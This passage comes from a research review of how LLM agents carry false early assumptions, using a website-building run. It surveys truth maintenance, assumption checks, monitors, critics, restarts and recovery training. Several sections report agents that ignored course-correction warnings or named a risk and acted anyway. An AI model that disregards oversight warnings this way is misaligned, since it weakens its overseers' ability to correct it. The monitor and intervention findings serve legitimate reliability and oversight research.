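A rule like the one in *PrefixGuard*, which made agents look something up between changes, enforces only a check that someone thought of in advance. A more general remedy is for the agent to list its assumptions, test the ones that matter, and withdraw anything that depended on an assumption that turns out to be false.

### Truth maintenance

AI researchers built programs that kept track of their assumptions long before language models. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, which stores each belief with its *justifications*, the sets of other beliefs that support it. A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. When a belief goes out, the system rechecks every belief that relied on it, then every belief that relied on those. If the system finds a contradiction, it traces the justifications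 back to the underlying assumptions and retracts one of them.

A belief that loses its support may still be true. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) notes the same distinction in the theory of belief change, between removing a belief and asserting its opposite.

Johan de Kleer's 1986 assumption-based version labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it. A set that leads to a contradiction is called a *nogood* and can no longer support any belief. According to *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of such systems, the labels let a program switch between sets of assumptions without recomputing what follows from each.

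The website run can be written in this form:

| Belief | Assumptions it rests on |
|---|---|
| F: step 2 would have printed an error if it had found no repository | F |
| D: the terminal displays everything that git and the shell print | D |
| The shell is inside the repository | F and D |
| The new branch belongs to the repository (step 6) | F and D |
| The pages are in the repository (steps 7 to 22) | F and D |
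| The pages have the right content | None of these |

F was the false one, since the line at step 2 prints nothing either way.

The two git commands at step 6 normally print something whether they succeed or fail, but the published log shows no output. If the log is complete, the missing output is evidence against D. Without D, the lack of output at step 2 isn't evidence of success either, so the agent would have to drop its belief about its location before writing any pages. It would have no reason to think it was in the right folder, though it wouldn't yet know it was in the wrong one. If the log is abridged and git did print an error, the error directly contradicted the belief.

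At step 23, git's error message contradicts the belief about where the pages are. F and D together become a nogood, and the system withdraws the beliefs about the branch and the location. It keeps the belief about the pages' content, so the agent would know to copy them into the repository instead of writing them again.

Doyle's system received its justifications from the program that used it. A language-model agent's beliefs are sentences, and the dependencies between them have to be inferred. *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to agents' memories, uses a language model to infer them under fixed constraints. If the model misses a dependency, the system won't withdraw beliefs that it should.

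### A record for each assumption

An agent doesn't need a full truth maintenance system to benefit from the idea. It could keep a short record for each important assumption, with five entries:

| Entry | Website run, after step 2 |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shell is inside the site's repository |
| Source | Inferred from a command that printed nothing |
| Status | Untested |
| Test | git rev-parse --show-toplevel |
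| Dependents | Every git command and the location of every page |

The test prints the path of the repository's top folder, or an error if the shell is outside a repository. This is more useful than pwd, which would have printed /app and left the agent to work out whether that was the right place.

An assumption's source matters because something the agent inferred when nothing contradicted it deserves less trust than a file path it saw printed. Recording what depends on the assumption shows how much work is at risk and what to withdraw if the assumption fails its test. The record doesn't need to include everything the agent believes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which proposes attaching assumptions to the security claims they support, aims for "visibility of critical assumptions, not exhaustive capture of every background belief".

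### When a test is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an assumption is false, *L* the work that would be lost if it is, and *c* the cost of the test. Testing pays when

p × L > c.

In the website run, one command would have protected about twenty steps of work. With *c* = 1 and *L* = 20, testing is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 5%, even though a 5% risk is far too low for a monitor to raise an alarm.

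The number of steps that rest on a claim can matter more than how likely the claim is to be false. If a claim has a 2% chance of being false, a one-step test is worth running when sixty steps rest on it, since the expected waste is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 steps, but not when only three do (0.02 × 3 = 0.06 steps).

*L* depends on what happens when the error is discovered. If the agent reliably copied its pages at step 23, it would lose only two or three steps, and the threshold would rise to between 33% and 50%. The actual agent never recovered from its false assumption, so it lost the whole run. If a test detects only half of false assumptions, the threshold doubles.

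The hardest quantity to estimate is *p*, because an agent that treats an assumption as settled will report a chance of error near zero. AMV-Guard, the system described in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses the agent's stated confidence as only one input. It uses a model fitted to past cases to estimate the chance that a stored fact is wrong, based on features such as the fact's age, source and consistency with other facts.

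They add the option of declining to act. In their example, an agent stored a shipping address sixty days ago. It might reasonably use the address unchecked for printed documents but confirm it before sending something valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check costs 1 and is right 90% of the time, and declining to ship costs 10.

| Loss if the address is wrong | Best decision |
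|---|---|
| Below about 31 | Ship without checking |
| About 31 to 720 | Check first |
| Above 720 | Decline without checking |

In the last row, the stakes are too high for an imperfect check, because the address still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong after the check confirms it. The example also illustrates the paper's more general point that a check has no value if its result can't change what the agent does.

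Wang, Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard on 640 simulated cases, repeated three times, and in many of them they had changed the facts behind an agent's memory. AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy given the same information. It completed 73.9% of tasks, about the same as checking everything (74.6%) and more than checking nothing (68.2%). Harm occurred in 7.0% of cases, compared with 28.0% when the agent checked everything. But AMV-Guard let only 44% of proposed actions proceed, so much of its safety came from declining to act. The cases were also unusually dangerous, since an agent that never checked did harm in more than two thirds of them. In ordinary work, checks would be worthwhile less often.

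### Correcting stored beliefs

The largest gains come from experiments where the agent's stored notes already contain the false belief. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent notes from earlier tasks, including one note they had made false. A note might record that a branch is unprotected when the project's rules now forbid overwriting it.

StateWise works on each proposed action that would change something:

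1. It removes or alters one note at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the action depends on that note.
2. It checks the notes that matter, using a command that only reads the environment or, for the developer's own preferences, a question to the developer.
3. It corrects any false note, has the agent plan again, and checks the new action before it runs.

The main test used 150 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent.

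| Condition | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| All notes correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| One note false | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| That note deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| One note false, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

One false note cut the success rate by more than half, and deleting it recovered little because the agent still lacked the information it needed. StateWise did better than the agent with correct notes, so correcting the false note can't explain all of its gain. The extra planning and checking may explain the rest.

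In a separate comparison, the researchers tried simply telling the agent to inspect the workspace and refresh any relevant information. The agent did so in 105 of 150 cases, but only 42.0% of outcomes were correct, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. Telling an agent to check its assumptions therefore seems to achieve little unless something identifies the assumption behind the action.

The test setup made StateWise's task considerably easier. The researchers specified in advance which facts each kind of action could depend on and how to check them, each case had one false note, and the developers who answered questions were simulated. The false belief was also already written down, whereas the website agent never recorded its false belief.

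A belief can also become false when something it rests on changes. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes an agent that remembers that a software library passed its security check. The library depends on a model signed with a certain key. Weeks later, a notice announces that the key has been revoked but doesn't mention the library.

The Tether system follows Doyle's approach closely. When the agent records a passed check, Tether stores which versions of other objects the result depends on. If any of them later fails, Tether marks the result as unsettled instead of failed, and the agent must check again. In simulated histories, an agent with an ordinary memory of facts published 62% of the objects that had become unsafe in this way. With Tether, it published 0.3%, using 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

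That result depended on recording the dependencies. Tether captured 99.8% of them when they appeared in the same conversation as the check. When they appeared in separate conversations, the agent published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the unsafe objects. The website agent's belief depended on an unstated assumption about how a shell command behaves, which would be harder to capture than a dependency listed in a build log.

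*TRACE* (2026) addresses changes that nobody announces as corrections. One model proposes pairs of statements in which the later one might invalidate the earlier, and a verifier checks each pair. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate an itinerary, but a later conversation about train travel doesn't.

### Conditions attached to each step

Developers can also write assumptions into the plan. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each step of a workflow *preconditions*, which must hold before it starts, and *postconditions*, which it should make true. It uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to check that each step's preconditions follow from the postconditions of earlier steps. For the website, "the shell is inside the repository" would be a postcondition of step 2 and a precondition of writing the pages.

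The proof assumes that each step satisfies its postconditions, but step 2 of the website run did not. A second part of Lean4Agent therefore checks in a run's log whether the postconditions held, using Lean, ordinary programs or a language-model judge.

The experiments used five models on 50 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks and 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed the check before running outperformed those that failed it by an average of 11.94%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because workflows with consistent conditions may also be better written in other ways. Revising workflows after studying their runs added 7.47% on the software tasks. Part of that gain may come from the agent's extra attempt at the same problem, which in some cases included feedback from the tests.

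The evidence is clearer for checks made after an action. *Done Is Not Correct*, the study of agents designing mechanical parts, found that requiring measurements before an agent could declare a part finished raised success from 64.1% to 77.6%. Among matched attempts, 25 changed from failure to success and four from success to failure. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared 144 matched pairs of runs with and without a check of the final state, and found that the check improved the score for correct final claims by 0.28. Both tests concern beliefs about finished work, but the same kind of check could follow an early step.

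An agent can sometimes choose an action that fails with an error if its assumption is false. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) compared ways of specifying an edit to a file. When a file had shifted by one line, edits that gave line numbers corrupted it 99.1% of the time. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed with an error instead, because the text wasn't where the agent expected it. The website agent could similarly have written a command that stopped with an error if the search found no repository.

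Althoubi also tested an automatic check of shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. Its check for missing programs raised no false alarms and could have shown the agent in the sudo run that sudo wasn't installed. The automatic check would probably have passed the website agent's command, which was valid but did something the agent didn't expect.

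### Whether agents act on the record

An accurate record does no good if the agent ignores it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with simulated purchasing projects in which a user asks for steps out of order, cancels some and mentions others again after they are finished. The agent must carry out each permitted step exactly once. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied how the agent received status information.

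| What the agent received | Projects with no errors |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, with software that refuses forbidden actions | 98% |

These results are for Qwen3-235B without reasoning before each turn. In one project, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. Agents that kept their own unverified list did better than agents given the accurate checklist, which is encouraging for records that agents write themselves. With reasoning switched on, the last two rows no longer differed significantly.

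The equivalent of the last row for a false early assumption would be a scaffold that blocks the agent from writing pages until a test has confirmed its location. The agent's statement that it was in the right place wouldn't be enough, just as the software in the experiment counted a step as done only when it received proof that the step had run.

A scaffold's refusals are only as good as the information behind them. On a customer-service benchmark with clear rules, enforcement raised the same model's success rate from 39% to 54%. On another benchmark, where the agent had to recognize from ordinary text when something was due, a smaller model did worse when the software's decisions were enforced than with the conversation alone. A scaffold can reliably enforce a rule that a folder must be inside a repository, but probably not a rule that the agent must have understood the request.

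### Asking the user

Agents can't test assumptions about what the user wants by running a command. They could ask the user, and the experiments on vague instructions showed that answers help, but agents seldom ask. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites studies in which models recognized an ambiguity when asked about it but otherwise answered directly, and in which agents named a risk and then acted anyway.

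Asking a question takes up someone's attention, so the testing rule requires a higher chance of error before the agent asks. If an interruption is as bad as ten wasted steps, and twenty steps depend on the answer, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 50%. *Value of Information* (2026) applies a similar calculation to agents that talk to users. The agent estimates how likely each answer to a multiple-choice question is and how each answer would change its decision.

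An agent that asks questions only when it is uncertain is bad at catching false beliefs it holds confidently. Peng and colleagues compared Ask-or-Assume, which asks when it is uncertain, with StateWise, which asks when an action depends on a fact it can't otherwise establish, even if it is confident. With a false note in memory, Ask-or-Assume completed the first of four related tasks correctly in 9.4% of sequences, and StateWise did so in 90.6%.

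Requiring approval for each action doesn't solve the problem either. With this requirement, the agent did nothing unsafe, but it completed only 23.2% of the tasks that required an action. Giving reasons for the action raised this to 29.6%. Refusing a bad action doesn't correct the false belief behind it, and the agent still has to find the right action.

### Controls that might have reached known failures

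For each of their 95 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues asked which kinds of control would have had access to the error and could have affected the part of the system where it was. A run can count for several controls.

| Control | How it works | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads evidence that the agent didn't use | 74% | 11 |
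| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and required evidence at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Environment re-check | Observes the environment before the agent relies on a belief | 43% | 17 |
| Stall rule | Stops or escalates a run that makes no progress | 40% | 14 |
| Source tracking | Records where each stored fact came from | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | A person inspects the work | 33% | 0 |
| Tests | Run automatic checks of the result | 21% | 8 |

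These percentages are Claude's judgements from the logs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The percentages also don't measure how well a control would work once it had access to the error. The judge and the task contract have the highest percentages, but judges that read whole runs usually missed the exact first mistake, and a monitor that knew the requirements still missed most lost runs.

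Source tracking was most often the best single control, mainly because these runs contained many fabrications, which a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected. Source tracking would have helped less in the website run, where the agent could have cited the empty response at step 2 as its source. Re-checking the environment would have caught that error more directly.

### Assumptions the agent doesn't notice

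All of this seems to require an agent to notice what it is assuming, and the website agent apparently didn't. If it had thought of its location as an assumption, it would probably have checked it. Testing every conceivable assumption instead would take far too much work.

One approach is to check for errors just before the agent acts. An agent may never notice that it has assumed something at step 2, but software can detect when it is about to change a file or send a message. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called BlackSwan that does this. Before each such action, the model states what the action should achieve, lists specific ways it could be wrong, and tests each one using earlier results or commands that change nothing.

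An agent that looks for reasons to doubt an action can find problems it would miss if it looked for support. Oh and colleagues give the example of an agent splitting a dinner bill among the people who attended. It may confirm the amount and the guest list but overlook a message in which one guest cancelled.

They tested BlackSwan on 417 difficult tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps such as email and payments. With Qwen3.5-27B, success rose from 58.4% to 84.7%. ACCORD, a system that checks whether the conditions for an action hold, reached 63.5% in their own reconstruction and 69.8% in its developers' report. They also varied the question and whether the model had to write down its answers before testing them:

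| Question | Answers written down first | Not written down first |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Changing the question made almost no difference unless the model wrote down its suspicions first. Oh and colleagues argue that a model that raises and checks concerns at the same time tends to choose ones it can easily dismiss. The result is the best evidence so far that models can find assumptions they would otherwise have overlooked, but the experiment measured completed tasks, so it doesn't show how many false assumptions the model found or missed.

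In the website run, the agent could have used this method at step 6, when it tried to create a branch. When running a git command, it is fairly obvious to suspect that the shell may not be inside the repository, and testing this takes one step.

Developers can also rely less on the agent to notice its own assumptions. AMV-Guard takes preconditions from the agent's tool descriptions as well as from a language model's proposals. *LedgerAgent* (2026) goes further and fills its record of facts directly from tool outputs, with no extra model calls. A scaffold for terminal work could likewise report the current folder and repository after every command. That would have given the website agent the information it needed at step 2, although the agent could still have overlooked it.

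*AssumptionMiner* (2026) has a model list its assumptions as it writes code, under six headings: input validation, data format, error policy, persistence, performance and security. Headings like these can prompt a model to consider things it would have skipped. But none of them obviously covers assumptions about which folder the agent is working in, so each kind of work probably needs its own set of headings.

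One limitation of testing is the extra computation it requires. On three of the four models compared, BlackSwan used 1.5 to 9.4 times as much computation as the same agent without it. It helped least on the strongest model, GLM-5.3-Flash, where success rose from 77.5% to 83.5%. Tests triggered by actions still take far less computation than testing every claim, which would mostly find harmless errors.

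Checks before an action also can't catch a required action that the agent never proposes. In the AppWorld runs, the most common error was a required change that the agent never made. BlackSwan left 16.1 such changes undone per 100 tasks, fewer than ACCORD's 24.9. If an agent wrongly believes that part of a task is already finished, the checks may have nothing to examine until it declares the whole task complete.

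## What to do after a warning

Suppose a monitor had interrupted the website run at step 10 to warn that the agent had never confirmed its location. The possible responses differ in how they treat the false belief and the files the agent has already written.

| Response | The false belief | Files already changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent | Stays in the record, next to the warning | Stay as they are |
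| Make a new plan | Often survives in the new plan | Stay as they are |
| Restore an earlier state | Disappears if the restored point comes before it, but may form again | Go back only if the scaffold restores them too |
| Restart | Disappears from the record, but may form again | Disappear if the new run gets a clean workspace |
| Stop | Ends with the run | Stay until someone cleans up |
| Finish, then retry | Lasts until the end of the first attempt | As for a restart |

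### Warnings and new plans

Of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, 34 included some response to the problem, usually a retry or a new plan. None removed the error completely, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically kept the old belief, and the problem came back in another form. This doesn't show that new plans never work, because a run saved by one wouldn't appear in a sample of failures.

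Agents may also ignore a warning. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that tells coding agents to correct course. In a manually reviewed sample of runs, the agent had ignored the instruction in 37% of the cases where it did not recover. Escapes from infinite loops made up 39% of the recoveries, and a loop is much easier to point out than a false belief about a folder.

A warning seems to help more if it supplies the missing fact. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up values. The researchers took 319 points at which an agent had stored a wrong value, edited the agent's history in different ways, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue, always with the wrong value still in the grid. The score was the share of the next few unfinished squares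 that were correct at the end.

| History given to the model | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| With a note that contains no information | 50.6% |
| With a note that identifies the error and gives the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had stored the right value | 43.7% |

The informative note raised the score by 15.2 points over the empty one, and 11.6 of those points came from the square it named. In a separate set of runs, a note giving only the right value raised the score by 11.7 points over the unedited history. A note that identified the error without giving the right value had no clear effect. A monitor that can only report a mistake may therefore help little, although the website agent could have looked up the right folder after being told of the mistake.

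The rewritten history did worse than no edit, even though it showed the correct value. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that the model may use its history to determine what work remains and skip whatever appears finished. But this doesn't explain why most of the loss was on squares that the edit didn't mention. The two edits also differ in other ways, such as whether the value appears in a user's note or in the agent's own action.

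### Restoring the files and the history together

Restoring an agent to an earlier point works only if that point comes before the error, and judges usually miss the exact step where the error occurred. Even if the right step were known, Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have started again with the same fault. In the other four, the error had spread to shared state that restoring the agent wouldn't fix.

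Claude made these judgements from the logs, and a second attempt may go differently from the first. In one SWE-bench run, the agent searched for the wrong file at step 6, but 9 of 32 continuations from just before that step succeeded.

A scaffold can restore earlier versions of files from a saved copy or, as in *Lost in Recovery* (2026), by replaying the agent's actions up to the chosen step. Neither method undoes changes outside those files. For example, the account that the agent renamed "Alex Turner" would keep that name. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite work showing that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already carried out, including payments.

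A restore can also leave the history inconsistent with the files. Pakhomov and colleagues measured the effect of such mismatches in AppWorld, the simulated set of apps. On 65 tasks, they stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then varied whether the history showed that the change had succeeded and whether the database contained it. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the whole task.

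| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 28% | 49% |
| History reports failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did best when the history was true. A false report of success led them to skip unfinished work, and a false report of failure led them to make duplicate changes. On tasks where the change had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again 51% of the time after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The failure message also included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success messages varied, so this difference in wording may explain part of the effect.

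Pakhomov and colleagues didn't test an actual restore, but their results suggest that restoring only the files or only the history would mislead the agent. If a scaffold returned the website's files to their state at step 2 and kept the later history, that history would refer to pages that no longer existed. If it cut the history and kept the files, the agent would find pages it had no record of writing.

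### False alarms and the agent's success rate

Any response that interrupts a run can also cause a run that would have succeeded to fail. Suppose a monitor watches 100 runs and stops 30% of the failing ones and 5% of the successful ones.

| Agent's success rate | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 4 |
| 30% | 21 | 1.5 |

The same monitor is useful for the weaker agent but hard to justify for the stronger one. Stopping a run does not by itself turn a failure into a success, so the monitor would lower the stronger agent's success rate from 80% to 76% while saving computation on ten runs.

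Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a general rule. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it disrupts. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). If an intervention rescues 10% of failures and disrupts 10% of successes, it helps only when the agent fails more than half the time.

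### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues tested a critic, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained to predict from each step whether the run would fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. This figure pools different tasks, so the critic may have scored well partly by recognizing hard tasks.

When the predicted risk of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The critic could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. The researchers tried each response with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones. The table gives the success rate without the critic, then the highest success rate among the four set-ups with it.

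| Agent | HotPotQA (factual questions) | GAIA (research questions) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. A trial on 50 of those tasks with Qwen-3-8B had put *r* at about 12% and *d* at about 56%, so intervention should help if more than 82% of runs fail, and about 89% did. But the estimate of *d* is very rough, because the agent solved only about five of the 50 tasks without help.

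Most of the harm seems to have come from the interruptions themselves. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B had a success rate of 57% with no interruptions, 51% with the critic at its usual threshold, and 49% with random interruptions about as frequent as the critic's. A critic with 14 billion parameters was no better at predicting failure. Explaining the warning didn't reliably help either. Replacing the standard text with an explanation written by the agent's own model raised success from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen-3-8B but lowered it from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax-M2.1.

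In every HotPotQA run that the critic spoiled, it had intervened in the first two steps. Typically the agent already had the right answer, abandoned it after the interruption and began unnecessary searches, which set off more alarms. Vasudev and colleagues recommend allowing no interventions that early. This advice is awkward for false early assumptions, since the website agent made its mistake at step 2. But HotPotQA questions often need only a step or two, so an interruption at step 1 may come near the end of the work.

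Testing the suspected belief first, and interrupting the agent only if that belief is false, would do less damage. A false alarm about the website agent's location would then waste only one command. Vasudev and colleagues tested only general warnings and retries, so their results don't count against such targeted checks.

### Stopping runs to save computation

Stopping a bad run can still help if the saved computation goes to other tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded coding runs under a fixed token budget. At each turn, a policy chose a task, drew one of that task's recorded runs at random, and deducted the tokens it used from the budget. The score was the number of different tasks solved before the budget ran out.

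Choosing tasks well mattered far more than stopping runs. A policy that used another model's results to favor tasks with a high chance of success per token solved 17 to 49 more tasks, out of 250, than one that relied on a monitor to stop runs after five turns. Adding the monitor to the better policy lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, too little to distinguish from no effect.

In simulations of better monitors, stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors score 0.50 to 0.55 that early in a run. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor gave no benefit until the budget reached 25 million tokens, probably because a small budget goes mostly to easy tasks, where few runs fail.

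The savings in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* seem to contradict this. The monitor built by Wang, Lyu and colleagues saved 14.6% to 20.4% of all tokens for four agents, with false alarms limited to about 5% of successful runs. For Qwen3.6-27B, the published rates imply that the monitor stopped about ten failing runs and three successful ones in every 100. The agent would then solve 63 tasks instead of 67 but use 80% of the tokens, so it would solve about 20% more tasks per token.

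The two studies differ in timing and baseline. Fail-Fast waits 20 steps before it raises an alarm, when there is more to detect. Its baseline policy also gives every task one full attempt, so giving up on hard tasks counts as a saving. The baseline policy in the replay study already avoided most hard tasks. A simple step limit saved 11.4% of tokens for the same agent, more than half of what Fail-Fast saved.

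### What to carry into a restart

Restarting the agent removes the false belief from its input but also discards correct work. To preserve some of that work, Wang, Lyu and colleagues gave the new agent only the code changes from the first attempt. They left out written summaries because these tended to lock the new agent into the old reasoning. The new agent starts with the original files, is told that the changes are unverified, and can inspect, apply or ignore them.

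They compared this with restarting from scratch, using Qwen3.6-27B and a looser false-alarm limit of 25%. The monitor stopped about 23 failing runs and 16 successful ones in every 100. The first two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Type of restart | Failures rescued per 100 runs | Successes lost per 100 runs | Final success rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 4.6 | 4.4 | 66.8% | 18% |
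| With the old changes available | 6.6 | 1.4 | 71.8% | 44% |

Restarting from scratch barely improved on the 66.6% success rate without restarts, because it turned almost as many successes into failures as failures into successes. Passing on the changes helped mostly by protecting good runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake.

Correcting the agent during its run gave mixed results in the same study. Feedback from Claude Sonnet 4 raised the success rate of the weaker Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%.

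The method would need changes for a case like the website run. It passes on only the edits made to files that existed at the start, so the new agent would never see the pages. The edits it does pass on can still reflect the old assumption, for instance if the first agent repaired the wrong function.

Shen and colleagues estimated the effect of restarting a run where a judge placed the error, using only the remaining steps. This would have lowered expected success by 0.04 with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge and by 0.07 with GPT-6 Astra. In failed runs, the judges often placed the error too late, leaving few steps for a new attempt. The newest judges would also have restarted eight in ten of the successful runs used as a check, lowering expected success by 0.46 each time. Restarting every run at step 10 would also have lowered expected success by 0.07.

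### Waiting until the run ends

Agents' confidence predicts failure much better at the end of a run than earlier, so Li and colleagues compared acting on it during the run with acting on it at the end. In the first method, the agent paused to reflect and replan whenever its confidence fell below 80. In the second, the agent finished the run and, if its final confidence was below 90, started again with a message that its previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts in total.

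For the same average number of steps, retrying at the end gave higher accuracy with both tested models on all three sets of research questions. Waiting until the end lets the agent change direction by itself during the run. The message about the previous answer also discourages the agent from reaching the same wrong conclusion again, which an ordinary restart doesn't do.

Retrying works well for research questions because searching the web leaves nothing to clean up. A coding agent would need a clean workspace for each attempt, and an agent that sends emails or payments can't take them back. The method also works only if the agent has doubts at the end, so an agent with a false belief may finish with high confidence and never retry.

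### How long to let a repair continue

A scaffold could instead let the agent attempt a repair, then intervene if the repair takes too long. Zhao and colleagues found that successful recoveries took a median of five steps and failed ones took 12, so a limit of five steps would cut off up to half of the successful ones. A limit of 12 would spare more of them but would not shorten about half of the failed ones. The scaffold would also have to recognize when a repair had begun, and an agent working smoothly in the wrong folder might never attempt one.

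Limits on length tend to penalize hard tasks too. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that failed coding runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent, but when agents were compared on the same task, the failed runs were shorter. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' study, length over the first ten turns had a within-task AUROC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance. A long repair is therefore weak grounds for ending a run, but it may be a good reason to stop repairing and test the assumptions behind the diagnosis, since an unnecessary test does little harm.

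### Training agents to recover

Agents that corrected their own errors more often would depend less on outside warnings. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B corrects its own errors on two tool-use benchmarks. A judge model found errors in 84% of the agent's runs. The agent later recovered from 19% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in only 14% of the runs with errors.

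ReflectPO trains on recoveries from the agent's own errors:

1. It finds a point where several attempts at the same task diverged and some did better, or where one attempt went in a loop.
2. A stronger model compares the attempts, or reads the loop, and writes a hint about what to reconsider.
3. The software restores the environment from shortly after the questionable actions, adds the hint, and lets the agent continue.
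4. Training rewards the new actions according to how much the final result improved, with the hint removed from the agent's input.

If the original run scored r_old and the new one r_new, each new action gets the credit

(r_new − r_old) / σ, limited to between −1 and 1,

where σ measures how much credit varies across the other training runs. Removing the hint matters because the agent won't have one when it works alone. Restoring the state after the error, instead of before it, also means that the agent has to practise dealing with the consequences.

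The average score on the two benchmarks rose from 39.6 to 45.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 33.2 to 36.6 for Qwen3-4B. In one run, the trained agent had to set a spending limit worth 20,000 yuan. It converted the amount to $2,857.14 but entered 20,000 as the limit. In its next step, the agent noticed the mistake and corrected it, even though it had received no error message.

Better recovery explains only part of ReflectPO's gain. Qwen3-8B recovered from a larger share of its wrong steps when trained with ReflectPO than with Reinforce++, a standard training method (up 2.5 percentage points), and corrected every error in a larger share of runs (up 2.7 points). It also made fewer errors. Changing only how training assigned credit, without any recovery runs, raised the average score from 41.3 to 43.2.
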